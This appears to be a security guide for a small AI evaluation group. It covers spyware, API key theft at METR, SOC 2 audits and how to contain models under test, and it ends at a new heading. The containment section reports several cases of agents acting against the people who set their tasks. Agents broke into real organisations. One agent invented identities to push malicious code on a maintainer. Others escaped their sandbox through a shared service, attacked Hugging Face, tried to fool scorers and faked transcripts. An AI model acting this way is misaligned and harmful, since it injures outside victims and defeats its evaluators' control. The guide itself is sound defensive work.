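Fernhill's first requirement should still be prompt updates. When a phone's maker fixes a flaw, spyware companies lose an expensive exploit, but only on phones that install the fix. Old exploits also spread to other attackers. In March 2026 Google's threat researchers described Coruna, a kit of 23 exploits that worked on iPhones running iOS 13 to 17.2.1. They had seen it used by a spyware company's customer, then by a suspected Russian espionage group, and finally by financially motivated criminals in China. The newest version it could attack dated from December 2023,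 so any phone with current software was safe from it.

Delay adds up over a year. Suppose Apple issues eight fixes a year for flaws that attackers are already using. The time a phone spends exposed to a known attack is

days exposed = fixes per year × days of delay

Installing each of eight fixes in two days instead of two weeks cuts a researcher's exposure from 112 days to 16. Automatic updates can lag behind a release by days or weeks, so Fernhill's engineer should message everyone on the day a fix comes out and ask them to install it by hand. Fernhill should also replace phones that no longer receive fixes.

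Apple's Lockdown Mode can sometimes stop attacks that use flaws Apple does not know about and so cannot fix with updates. It does this by removing features that attackers tend to exploit. It blocks most message attachments, link previews, and FaceTime calls from strangers, switches off some of the complex technology that speeds up websites, and refuses most wired connections while the phone is locked. The owner must turn it on in the settings of each device.

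The evidence for Lockdown Mode is better than for most defences against spyware. In 2023 Citizen Lab found that phones in Lockdown Mode had warned their owners when Pegasus customers tried one zero-click attack. Later that year Citizen Lab reported a different Pegasus attack, and Apple confirmed that Lockdown Mode would have blocked it. The Coruna kit stopped when it detected Lockdown Mode. In March 2026 Apple told TechCrunch that it knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode.

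Apple's statement is the weakest item on that list, because Apple sells the phones, it can only count attacks it has discovered, and relatively few people use Lockdown Mode. Citizen Lab suspected that NSO had learned to recognise phones in this mode after the 2023 warnings, perhaps to avoid triggering them. An attacker who skips such a phone still spares its owner, but another might take the time to find a way in. Citizen Lab urges people at risk to switch the mode on, though its Serbian report gives no example of the mode blocking an attack.

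Fernhill should ask everyone with an iPhone to try Lockdown Mode for two weeks. Some websites will load slowly or look odd, and shared photo albums will disappear, but most people can tolerate this. The researchers on the pathogen project should keep it on permanently. Anyone who turns it off should tell the engineer, who can remove sensitive accounts from that phone.

Android 16, which Google released in 2025, includes a similar setting called Advanced Protection, which is separate from Google's account programme of the same name. It blocks the installation of apps from outside approved stores, restricts USB connections while the phone is locked, and restarts a phone that has stayed locked for three days. These measures would make it harder to install a program like NoviSpy, although an officer who had the passcode could try to switch them off. The setting is newer than Lockdown Mode and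 has no comparable public record of blocking mercenary spyware.

Ad blocking costs little and makes the web faster. A good blocker stops the browser from contacting the ad auction, so a buyer like Discover-Tech never learns that the researcher has opened the page. According to the newsletter This Week in Security, even the FBI recommends ad blockers. This protection is weaker on phones. Doctorow (2026), in *Israeli ad-tech company was a delivery system for "mercenary spyware"*, points out that blocking ads is easy in a browser, but that modifying an app to remove them is illegal.

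Staff can avoid much of this by deleting free ad-supported apps and using the same services in a browser with an ad blocker. The engineer can also set phones to use a filtering service that blocks address lookups for known advertising companies, which covers apps too, though imperfectly. Staff should refuse apps permission to track them and delete the advertising identifier where the phone allows it. Smalley reports that another customer of Discover-Tech was matching these identifiers to phone numbers. These steps don't hide the phone's internet address, so a determined buyer might still recognise a researcher at home.

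Restarting a phone every morning takes a minute and removes spyware that runs only in memory, as much modern spyware does. But an attacker with a working zero-click exploit can reinfect the phone the same day, so restarting mainly helps against attackers who have lost the exploit since the first infection or who do not want to risk exposing it by using it every day.

A separate phone for sensitive work protects more, if it stays separate. It should have its own number and Apple or Google account, which staff disclose only to project colleagues, and no social media, games or personal email. An attacker who knows only the researcher's ordinary number has no obvious address to send an exploit to, and a phone that shows no advertisements can't be infected through one. Four phones at about $500 each would cost about $2,000. People tend to break the separation by using the second phone for a quick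 search when the first has run out of battery, or by adding a friend as a contact.

The separate phone does not protect conversations, because the researcher will probably have her ordinary phone in her pocket. Fernhill can ask people to leave all phones and smart watches in a box outside the room when they discuss the pathogen finding or a developer's secrets. This also covers visitors and the staff member whose phone is ten years old.

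Keeping sensitive material off phones is the most dependable measure, since it works even against an undetected exploit. Fernhill's engineer can set the shared documents so that the finding, the interview notes and the hidden-reasoning transcripts open only on approved computers. A phone that cannot open them might drop from 9 to 4 on Fernhill's scale, with a harm score of 2 for the calendar, contacts and everyday messages, and a recovery score of 2. The change takes an afternoon and also covers personal phones that the engineer has no right to inspect. It will annoy the director, who likes to read drafts on trains and may need a small laptop instead.

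A small group like Fernhill should first take the sensitive material off phones, then make sure every phone updates quickly, then add Lockdown Mode and ad blocking. Separate phones are worth buying only for people who must discuss the finding away from a computer.

### The first day after a warning

Since 2021, Apple has sent threat notifications to users in more than 150 countries. A notification means Apple has evidence that somebody targeted the user with mercenary spyware. It does not prove that the attack succeeded, but Citizen Lab advises people to assume it did until an expert has examined the phone. WhatsApp and Google send similar warnings, which staff should treat the same way.

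A fake warning would make an excellent phishing message. *Apple Warns More Users About Mercenary Spyware Attacks* (2025) explains that the real ones never ask the user to click a link, install anything, or give a password or code by email or phone. A researcher who receives one should do the following on the same day:

1. Using a different device, type the address of Apple's account page by hand and sign in. A genuine notification also appears there.
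2. Stop using the phone, and move it away from places where people talk. Do not wipe it, because that would destroy the evidence.
3. Tell the engineer in person or from a colleague's device, since the attacker may be reading messages on the phone.
4. Contact an expert. Access Now runs a free helpline that is open day and night. Ask before updating or restarting the phone, in case that removes traces.
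5. Have the engineer use a clean computer to log the phone out of every work account, change the passwords, and replace any API key that the phone could reach.
6. Write down what the phone held, and which sensitive conversations took place near it.

Fernhill should contact Access Now's helpline before it needs help. The helpline supports civil society, such as journalists and human rights defenders, and an AI evaluator may not obviously qualify, particularly if it is a company. If Fernhill does not qualify, the engineer needs the name of a commercial forensics firm and a rough idea of the price.

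Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2023) describes how two members of Serbian civil society got support by taking their Apple warnings to the SHARE Foundation, which arranged for Amnesty and Access Now to help examine the phones independently. Citizen Lab also recommends that family members, collaborators and other close contacts of anyone Apple has warned have their phones checked. At Fernhill, that means at least the other researchers on the project, and perhaps someone at the developer.

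Fernhill should tell the developers the same day that it has received a warning and cut the phone off, because the attacker may have heard their secrets too. It should not wait for the forensic result, which can take weeks. The list of exposed conversations should go back at least several months. The traces on the Serbian student's phone dated from around the new year, and the public learned of them in September.

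## Protecting model keys, servers and evaluation records

After Fernhill takes its sensitive material off phones, the material will still be on servers, in databases and behind API keys. METR lost an API key in March 2026 and came close to exposing sensitive records in May. It published its account of both incidents in August, after showing a draft to several of the AI companies it works with and making minor wording changes. Its security consultant, Calif, checked METR's findings on the March theft and made its own assessment of the damage. The rest is METR's own account, though METR discloses several mistakes it could have left out.

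### The March theft

A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon and controlled them through a web page written mostly by AI. The researcher deliberately put the page on the public internet but required a Google login. A flaw in the code made the login check fail open, meaning that a fault left the page unlocked instead of locking everyone out. The check stopped working without warning, and for several days anyone who found the page could give the agents instructions.

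METR suspects that the attacker was looking for pages of this kind. Nearly every website needs a certificate, and issuers record these in public logs, so a new site's name becomes public almost immediately. A name that mentions agents or language models suggests that the server behind it holds an API key. The attacker asked one of the agents for its key and got it. They also added their own login credential to the server so that they could return, and spent three weeks running public models on METR's account. The credits they used were worth about $600,000, though the developer had given them to METR for free.

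METR gives two reasons for not noticing sooner besides the missing bill and its staff's familiarity with strange error messages. Its usage dashboard did not show everyone the requests that the developer had refused because the account had reached its rate limit (a cap on use over a short period), and at the time nobody could set a spending limit on that kind of key.

METR eventually realised that the extra usage did not come from any evaluation and traced it to the server. It cut off all the researcher's access, shut the server down, kept a copy of it for investigators and replaced every credential on it. It also copied and wiped the researcher's laptop and told the developer. Replacing only the API key would have left the attacker with a working login to the server.

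### The May campaign

In early May, an unnamed source warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They relied heavily on AI agents to find weaknesses. They tried passwords leaked from other sites, tried to obtain OAuth tokens, scanned newly launched services and sent phishing messages to staff. METR switched off nearly all its public services and suspended its staff's access to sensitive data until it understood the scope of the attack.

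METR also had an undetected bug in its public transcript viewer, a site for reading test runs it has released. The site had a route for sending read-only queries to a database, which normally returned only public records. The bug allowed outsiders to access unpublished records too, including sensitive model output that METR had misfiled in the database.

The hackers had probed this route in passing before METR heard about the campaign. METR took the route down during the general shutdown, then put it back a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR took the route offline again and paid a reward.

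METR believes that the hackers saw no unpublished data. To get the sensitive transcripts, they would have had to find the bug, exploit it, pick out the right records and download them without causing an error message. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on METR's own logs. METR later extended its logging of database queries, so its records for that period may have gaps.

METR learned of the campaign from a tip, and a stranger told it about the bug. Comet, whose Opik platform leaked 29 keys in October, heard about the unusual activity from an AI provider, according to Brinsa. A smaller evaluator will probably depend on outsiders even more. It can publish an address for reporting security flaws, make sure somebody reads the messages, and set aside a few hundred dollars for rewards.

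### What failed and what held

In March, METR had no formal review for web applications that researchers put online, so nobody else checked the login code. The server also held a developer's real API key, with no spending limit, where an agent could read it. But the researcher had no access to sensitive data or credentials, so the key gave access only to public models. METR found no sign that the attacker obtained anything else.

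This was due partly to good design and partly to luck. METR's information barriers limited who had sensitive keys, but as far as its account shows, only their own caution would have stopped a researcher with such a key from setting up the same kind of server.

METR made three separate mistakes in May: it connected a public site to a database of unpublished results, stored sensitive output in that database, and put the site back online before finding the bug. The login defences apparently worked, since METR does not report that the hackers took over any account.

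The March incident cost METR more, but the May incident, which cost only a reward, was more dangerous. METR could replace a key to public models, whereas nobody could have recalled the sensitive transcripts if the hackers had downloaded them.

### How a proxy keeps keys away from researchers and agents

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations, normally reads a developer's key from a setting on the machine that runs the test (UK AISI, *Model Providers*). An agent that can run commands on that machine may be able to read the key too. The March attacker exploited a similar arrangement.

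METR's production platform avoids this by sending requests through a proxy, a server that sits between the researchers and the developers. METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)* describes how it works:

1. A researcher's program sends its request to the proxy with a token that identifies the researcher.
2. The proxy checks the token and whether the researcher belongs to the group allowed to use that model.
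3. The proxy attaches the developer's key, which the researcher never sees, and forwards the request.
4. It logs who made the request, which model answered and how many tokens it used, with an estimate of the cost.

Unlike the key stolen in March, a stolen researcher's token would work only for that researcher's models, only until it expired, and only from inside METR's private network, because the proxy is not on the public internet.

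METR's proxy returns the same response when a researcher requests a model they may not use as when they request one that does not exist, so nobody can discover an unreleased model by guessing names. It also sends each developer's key only to approved addresses, which prevents an attacker with an administrator's login from redirecting requests to their own server and collecting the keys. For some developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, the proxy can now request a temporary credential when it needs one, so METR does not have to store keys.

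A proxy holds all the keys in one place, so it needs the strictest protection of any server the evaluator runs. Researchers can also bypass it, and METR's instructions explain how to run a test with a personal key instead. After someone's rights are revoked, tokens that the proxy has already accepted can keep working for about an hour. Under METR's ordinary settings, a test carries the token of the person who started it, so code inside the test may be able to act as that person. METR advises administrators to keep a separate account for everyday work.

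### METR's other controls

METR has listed the security controls it had on 17 February, weeks before the theft. The table combines that list with the changes METR made after the two incidents. The last two columns are judgments about what each control can and cannot do.

| Control | In place by | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware keys as the only way to log in | February | Fake login pages, and passwords leaked from other sites | API keys, which work without a login |
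| Approved devices for most services | February | A stolen login used from an unknown computer | Data and keys that staff copy elsewhere |
| Approved software only on METR's computers | February | Malicious programs on work laptops | Servers that staff rent themselves |
| Information barriers | February | One stolen account opening every project | Records filed in the wrong place |
| Proxy that checks each model request | February | Use of models outside a person's group | Developers' keys held outside the proxy |
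| Extra encryption for some documents | February | Reading files through a rogue app or a copied file | An attacker in control of an approved computer |
| Separate systems for public sites | After May | A mistake on a public site exposing internal data | Sensitive files that somebody publishes by mistake |
| Shorter-lived credentials | After the incidents | Use of a copied credential weeks later | A theft that takes minutes |
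| Usage alerts | After the incidents | Long thefts of model access | Quiet copying of a few transcripts |

The February controls protected METR's own computers and its main platform well, but the stolen key was not on either. METR has since tightened its rules on putting its keys or data on outside machines and now reviews any application a researcher wants to make public.

The usage alerts only partly solve the problem. METR's system escalates an alert if nobody resolves it within 12 hours. At the March rate, thieves would have used about $14,000 in that time. That is far less than $600,000, but 12 hours is still long enough to ask a sensitive model many questions. Alerts also work only if people take them seriously, and METR has been trying to remove the false ones that had taught its staff to ignore them.

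Logs are useful only if they go back far enough. According to METR's *Security*, the documentation for its evaluation platform, most of the platform's application logs expire after 14 days unless an administrator changes the setting, so the earliest records of a three-week theft would be gone before it ended. The log of model requests does not expire by default, so METR could still reconstruct such a theft, but an evaluator copying these settings should keep the other logs for longer.

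### Keeping records in the right place

The sensitive output that METR found in its general database shows why correct labels matter. On METR's current platform, an administrator who adds a model must record whether its answers include hidden reasoning. If nobody has recorded this for an older model, the platform treats its answers as though they might. For instance, it will not show staff the stored text of their own past requests to that model. Failing closed in this way means a missing label slightly inconveniences staff, whereas the opposite rule could reveal a developer's secrets.

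Labels can also become wrong later. If an administrator deactivates a model and a public catalogue lists a model of the same name, the platform adds it again as a public model and treats the old model's data as belonging to the group for public models. METR's instructions therefore tell administrators to mark models as retired instead.

Researchers often use one AI model to search or grade another model's transcripts, which sends the transcripts to the reading model's developer. An evaluator that works with two rival companies could leak the hidden reasoning of one company's model to the other this way, without any attacker. METR's platform blocks this by default. A model may read another model's non-public transcripts only if the same company serves both or an administrator has recorded a different agreement. The platform cannot stop a researcher from pasting a transcript into a chatbot.

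### What the SOC 2 report certifies

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on how an organisation protects the systems it runs. Developers and other clients often ask for one before they share confidential material. A Type I report covers whether the organisation had suitably designed controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether those controls worked over a period, usually several months.

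METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* is a Type I report. The auditor, Insight Assurance, concluded that METR had described its evaluation platform fairly and had designed suitable controls as of 1 August 2025. The report has some value because an outside firm examined the design and METR had to commit in writing to measures such as quarterly access reviews, background checks, and a yearly test of its incident response plan. METR had about 30 staff at the time, so a small nonprofit can obtain such a report.

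The auditor's opinion in METR's SOC 2 report is narrower than the word "certified" might suggest. The auditor concluded that METR's controls would give reasonable assurance "if its controls operated effectively as of that date", but did not test whether they did. It also assumed, without checking, that Amazon, which hosts the platform, had suitable controls. The report covers only security, and leaves out the other four SOC 2 categories (availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy). Confidentiality is arguably just as relevant as security for an evaluator.

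The auditor also did not examine developer sandboxes, where staff try things out, or any account outside the main platform, because METR's description excludes them. A researcher's personal server would have been outside that boundary, so the report does not cover the kind of machine the attacker broke into in March. A Type II report with the same boundary would not have covered it either.

A Type I report also goes out of date. The auditor signed this one on 16 December 2025, four and a half months after the date it describes, and the theft followed in March. The listed controls include monitoring that sends alerts when activity crosses a set threshold, but METR had no threshold that caught $29,000 a day of extra model use.

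METR chose the controls, as organisations do in any SOC 2 report, and some are looser than its actual practice. The audited rule allows a password with a second step, or a login credential for servers, while according to METR's February list, its central login system accepts only FIDO2. A developer reading the report should therefore ask what lies outside the audit's boundary and what the evaluator does beyond the listed controls, because the answers will be more informative than the auditor's conclusion.

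### Fernhill's first three changes

METR responded to the incidents partly by hiring. It now has a security lead and more help from Calif, and it has advertised for more staff. Its advert for a *Chief Information Security Officer* lists a salary of $402,048 to $578,583 a year and states that some areas of security have no owner. Its advert for a *Platform Engineer, Application Security* lists at least $328,000. Fernhill has only half of one engineer's time, so it has to prioritise, and its ranking of holdings suggests an order.

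The pathogen finding scores 9 on Fernhill's scale and the other hidden-reasoning transcripts score 6, while the keys for public models score 1. The engineer should therefore create two stores. One holds results from public models and is open to all the researchers. The other is restricted and holds everything else, with each project's records open only to the researchers on that project. Any new record goes into the restricted store unless its model is on a short list of public ones. If the engineer forgets to add a public model to the list, a researcher has to ask for access to something harmless, which is easy to fix.

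She should also write a small program that searches the general store every week for the names of unreleased models and for hidden reasoning. A search like this might have found METR's misfiled output before a stranger found the bug. Because Fernhill works with two developers, it needs a rule that no model from one developer reads transcripts from the other's models. The whole job might take three or four days.

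**Internal systems should stay off the public internet.** Fernhill can publish its transcripts as ordinary files in a cloud account with no connection to its other systems. Visitors cannot send queries to a plain file, so a bug like the one METR had in May would expose nothing. Two people should check each batch before it is published, because separation does not stop someone from publishing the wrong file.

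Researchers' own tools belong on a private network that only staff devices can join. Then, if a login page lets everyone in by mistake, only colleagues can reach it. Researchers set up personal servers when the official route is slow, so banning them will not work by itself. The engineer should prepare a standard server that is private by default and that anyone can start in ten minutes. She should check anything that must be public before it goes online. Staff should keep the names of developers and unreleased models out of web addresses, since public certificate logs would reveal them.

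**A proxy with spending limits would reduce losses from a stolen key.** Fernhill could use LiteLLM, a free program that can hold the developers' keys and issue each researcher a substitute key with a spending limit, according to OpenClaw's *LiteLLM*. If a researcher normally uses $50 of public models a day and has a daily limit of $200, a thief who used the substitute key unnoticed for three weeks could spend 21 × $200 = $4,200, under 1% of what METR's thieves took. A researcher who needs more for a large test could ask for a higher limit until the test ends.

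A limit on each person also makes thefts easier to see. If Fernhill uses between $2,000 and $10,000 a day, an extra $1,500 looks like an ordinary test, but it is thirty times the normal amount on the account of someone who usually spends $50. The limit also works at weekends, when the engineer is not reading alerts, because the proxy refuses requests once the day's allowance has run out.

The keys for the two unreleased models should be on a second proxy that only researchers on those projects can reach, so that a flaw in the everyday proxy does not expose them. Spending limits protect these keys less well, because a thief could learn a lot about an unreleased model from $200 of questions. Short-lived tokens and the private network matter more for these keys.

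Until the proxy is ready, the engineer can check for unusual use by hand. Anthropic lets customers see each key's usage by the minute and the requests it refused because of rate limits. METR's staff needed to see both in March. Some companies sell proxies with automatic warnings. Cloudflare's *Track AI spend and catch anomalous usage with User Insights* (2026) describes one that flags users when their usage suddenly looks abnormal. But a hosted proxy passes every request through another company's computers, so Fernhill should not use one for unreleased models unless the developer agrees.

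The spending limits would probably have saved METR the most money, but they come third because they mainly protect money, which Fernhill can most easily afford to lose. The engineer can still set them on the first afternoon, wherever a developer offers them, since each key takes only a few minutes. Fernhill should wait to get a SOC 2 report until a developer requires one. By then, these three changes would be part of the design that the auditor examines.

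## Containing the models under test

Fernhill's proxy and private network protect its keys and records from human attackers, but they do much less to contain a model running on one of Fernhill's own servers. In many tests, the evaluator gives the model a task and a computer. Software passes the model's commands to that computer and returns the results hundreds of times, without anyone approving each step. Evaluators often switch off the public version's safeguards to measure the most the model can do. If the computer has an API key, internet access or the file that determines the score, the model can use those too.

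A model under test fits none of the five kinds of attacker Fernhill has considered, since it has no customer and nothing to sell. In the incidents of summer 2026, the models were trying to complete the task their testers had set. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA now treat such incidents as a separate kind of event. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits.

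### Irregular's offline test

Many of the hacking tests that Irregular runs for developers are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text called the flag. One scenario involved a dishonest employee attacking a made-up company. *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that Irregular's engineers normally check that an invented company name is not already in use, but this time they missed a little-known website with the same name. The test environment also had internet access by mistake.

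In most runs the model attacked the simulated company, but in a few it attacked the real website. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models got into the site through a basic weakness, then found and used credentials for operating it. According to its instructions, the model was offline.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a search of 141,006 of the company's own test runs for similar cases. It found six, about one in 23,500, in which Claude models broke into real organisations from or through Irregular's environment. In four of them, the model broke into the company with the matching name and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, the model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran in the hour or so it was online. In the sixth, the model broke into an unrelated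 company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. Opus 4.7, the older model used in the first four runs, also recognised that its target was real but carried on each time.

The earliest of these runs dates from April. Anthropic did not notice until late July, when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to look. The two victims Anthropic could reach had not noticed either.

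Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, but Anthropic describes three. Anthropic also blames a misunderstanding between the two companies about internet access, and Irregular now plans to agree each test's set-up with its customers in writing. If a specialist company and a large developer can misunderstand each other about this, Fernhill should not rely on a supplier's word that a test is offline.

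### The UK AI Security Institute's online test

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, in which seven models attempted one hacking challenge on two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

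Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. An agent also left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says only a person's vigilance prevented it in several cases.

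On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August.

No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. The isolation protected AISI but not the strangers the agents could reach over the internet. AISI had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also found that faulty instructions in some runs had made the task look impossible without going outside the exercise. Some agents went outside it even with correct instructions, so the faulty instructions explain only part of the behaviour.

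### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit known software flaws. The benchmark's developers had not realised that some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI ran the test itself, but the agents sought the kind of material that evaluators hold.

The agents had no direct internet access, but they shared an internal service for installing software. According to OpenAI's technical report, they used it to leave messages for one another and, from 8 July, exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, partly with credentials that its users had left exposed online. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack.

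Two days after detecting the activity on its own side, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had been looking for the test's solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, concluded instead that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the scorer worked. The report, based on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

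Within hours, agents had worked out the rule that generated every flag, so they hardly needed the answers. But they had read the benchmark's paper and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for a way to fool that check. As far as the investigators understand, OpenAI had never implemented the check.

Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that some agents did join the attack to find particular solutions or credentials, so OpenAI's first explanation was incomplete rather than wrong. The investigators' finding is also limited, because OpenAI supplied the data and the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Still, the attacking agents' written reasoning is better evidence of their motives than a statement OpenAI issued within two days.

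### What this means for answer keys

Fernhill gave its held-out questions and scoring code a priority of 4, mainly with human thieves in mind. A model that can reach the scoring files may also alter them. If nobody noticed, Fernhill could publish a wrong result and have no clean record to correct it from. This risk raises the recovery score from 2 to 3 and the priority from 4 to 6.

A group can also lose its test answers to a model that somebody else is testing. OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host material for their benchmark. An evaluator that publishes a paper about its test and keeps the answers on a file-sharing site is a similar target. Fernhill's answers belong in its restricted store, and its papers don't need to mention where the answers are kept.

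For its own tests, Fernhill can divide the work among three machines:

1. The model's commands run on the first, which holds no answers, no scoring code and no keys.
2. The second calls the model through the proxy and writes the transcript, so the model cannot edit the record of its own run.
3. The third holds the answers and scores the result after the run has ended. The first machine has no connection to it.

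The second machine matters because agents in the ExploitGym tests faked parts of some transcripts and tried, without success, to rewrite the main record. The third should not release any score while other runs of the same test continue, because in July some agents ended their own runs to learn how the scorer would respond. If scoring a task means running code that the model wrote, Fernhill should do it on a fourth, disposable machine, so that the code never runs on the machine that holds the answers. Each run should have its own randomly generated flag, so that working out one flag doesn't help an agent find the others.

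Someone should also solve every task by the intended route before a model attempts it, because impossible or apparently impossible tasks preceded the trouble at both OpenAI and AISI. Telling the model that it may report a task as broken takes little effort, although nobody has yet shown how much that helps.

### Checking that a test is isolated

Irregular's environment was supposed to be offline, but nobody had checked. Fernhill's engineer can check by putting her own server on the public internet, then running a script in the test environment that tries to contact the server by every route the machine has. If the server receives anything, the environment is not isolated. She should repeat the check before each batch of runs because settings change. Ideally, someone who didn't build the environment should do the checking.

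This check finds open connections but not unknown flaws, so OpenAI's environment would probably have passed. Organisations can reduce the risk from unknown flaws by giving the test machine fewer connections. If the engineer installs all the necessary software beforehand, the machine doesn't need a shared service to fetch more. For tests that need some network access, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend allowing only a strict list of addresses and routing all traffic through a monitored gateway.

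Irregular concluded that it must recheck before every run that no real website uses its invented names, because people register new sites all the time. Fernhill can avoid most of that work by buying the web address of each fictional company, for perhaps $10 a year each. It still has to block the models' internet access, since one model at Irregular went to a site whose name was only similar to an invented one.

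**Credentials.** OpenAI had given many of its agents the same credential for the software service. At AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a credential that another developer's agent had left in public. Each run at Fernhill should have its own credentials, which expire when the run ends. The engineer should then delete the machine used for the run.

**Instructions.** Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if its prompt had explained which systems were in scope. Fernhill should write such prompts, but it cannot depend on them. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and Opus 4.7's four runs support that warning.

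**Alerts.** Monitoring a model during a hacking test is hard because the permitted behaviour already looks like an attack. Irregular estimates that incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If software checked 10,000 transcripts, only one of which contained an incident, and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, staff would have to read about 100 harmless transcripts to find the real incident.

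Network traffic is a much clearer signal. An offline test should produce none, so a single outgoing connection is enough to raise an alarm, and the firewall can shut the machine down automatically. AISI's alert also came from data leaving a machine, although the institute's general security monitoring caught it, not a monitor built for the test.

### When to stop, and when to tell the developer

An alert helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, eleven days before the agents began the activity that led to Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and found the agents using the software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. By 5 July the agents had taken control of the service, and OpenAI shut it down and made repairs. OpenAI resumed its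 hacking tests on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way through.

Fernhill should therefore write its stop rule before it starts a test, when nobody is under pressure to finish. It might read as follows:

- Stop every run of a test if any run makes an unexpected connection, uses a credential that Fernhill did not give it, exchanges information with another run, or leaves a gap in its log.
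- Whoever sees the alert stops the runs, without asking permission.
- Disconnect the machines but keep them, because investigators will need them.
- Resume only when two people agree on the cause and the isolation check has passed again.

OpenAI most needed the last condition. NIST, NSA and CISA also make checking the containment a separate step before any agent restarts, and they recommend drills. Fernhill could run a drill in an hour by triggering a false connection on a Friday afternoon and timing the response.

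The developer also needs to know quickly, since the same model may be running in other tests.

| Incident | Began | Noticed | Tests stopped or contained | Others told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Irregular's environment | April | 23 July | 23 July | Irregular and the victims, 27 July |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | Within about an hour | OpenAI, 3 August |
| Hugging Face | 8 July | 19 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July |

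AISI spent the days after the alert reviewing all 122 runs, which may explain the delay. A developer can act on much less information, so Fernhill should promise a first message within 24 hours. The message needs to include only the model, the test, the time, who may have been affected, and whether the runs have stopped. Fernhill should tell any outside victims on the same day.

A flaw in Fernhill's test environment would concern both of the developers it works with, so Fernhill can tell them both. A transcript of one developer's model misbehaving would be confidential from the other, so Fernhill can send it to the model's owner alone. Irregular recommends agreeing in advance how to share transcripts after an incident. In August OpenAI planned to review how it settles isolation, credentials, stop conditions and notification with outside testers, so Fernhill will probably have to settle these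 points anyway.

### What a government institute can do that Fernhill cannot

UK AISI had a security team watching its network and staff who could start reading transcripts within minutes. After the incident, it paused its highest-risk hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) reported on 1 October that several of the institute's teams, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, had tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring. The institute could then resume most of its work, about nine weeks after the alert.

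If the same alert reached Fernhill while its engineer was on holiday, the agents might run for another week. Fernhill's staff of twelve would also be too small to carry out the investigation. METR and Redwood put three people on OpenAI's premises for six days and used roughly $400,000 of free model credits to investigate the agents' behaviour alone.

METR falls between the two. It has challenged AI agents to hack its own infrastructure (METR, 2026), which is a good way for a group to find weaknesses if it can contain the attempt. In August it reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its tests. This is mildly reassuring, though Irregular's incidents stayed hidden for about three months.

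In all three incidents, the model could run code, it had some route out of the test environment, and safeguards were reduced. Fernhill can use this combination to decide what to host.

| Test | Host it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers without tools, safeguards on or off | Yes | The model cannot act, so the danger lies in the transcript |
| Offline coding tasks, safeguards on | Yes, after the isolation check | A mistake exposes little if the machine holds no keys or answers |
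| Offline hacking tasks, safeguards off | Only in short runs while the engineer is at work | One open connection would complete the combination |
| Hacking tasks with internet access, safeguards off | No | Strangers would depend on half an engineer noticing in time |
| Large numbers of agents sharing a service | No | They can pool what they learn |
| Tasks that need real accounts, money or customer data | No | The harm would be real from the first mistake |

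The second row lets Fernhill do most ordinary measurements of ability, and the first covers its pathogen work, which consists of questions.

Irregular would object that hacking tests are less realistic without internet access, since real attackers use it, and that a developer could then release a model more dangerous than its scores suggest. This is a serious drawback, but Fernhill can contribute to a test without hosting it. It can design the tasks and read the transcripts while a developer or a government institute runs the machines, although the host then has more control over the evidence. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues that AI companies should be testing their models' hacking abilities even more than outside evaluators, according to *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

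Fernhill should send both developers a list of what it will refuse to do before either asks for a test. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation before a release, and a director with that deadline will find it hard to turn down a developer whose goodwill she depends on.

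## Staff, contractors, sources and legal demands

Refusing to run the riskiest tests limits the harm a model can do from Fernhill's machines, but Fernhill could still lose much of what it holds without a break-in. A contractor could lend a friend a login, a researcher could let slip a developer's name over dinner, or a court could order the director to hand over her notes.

### The Mythos case

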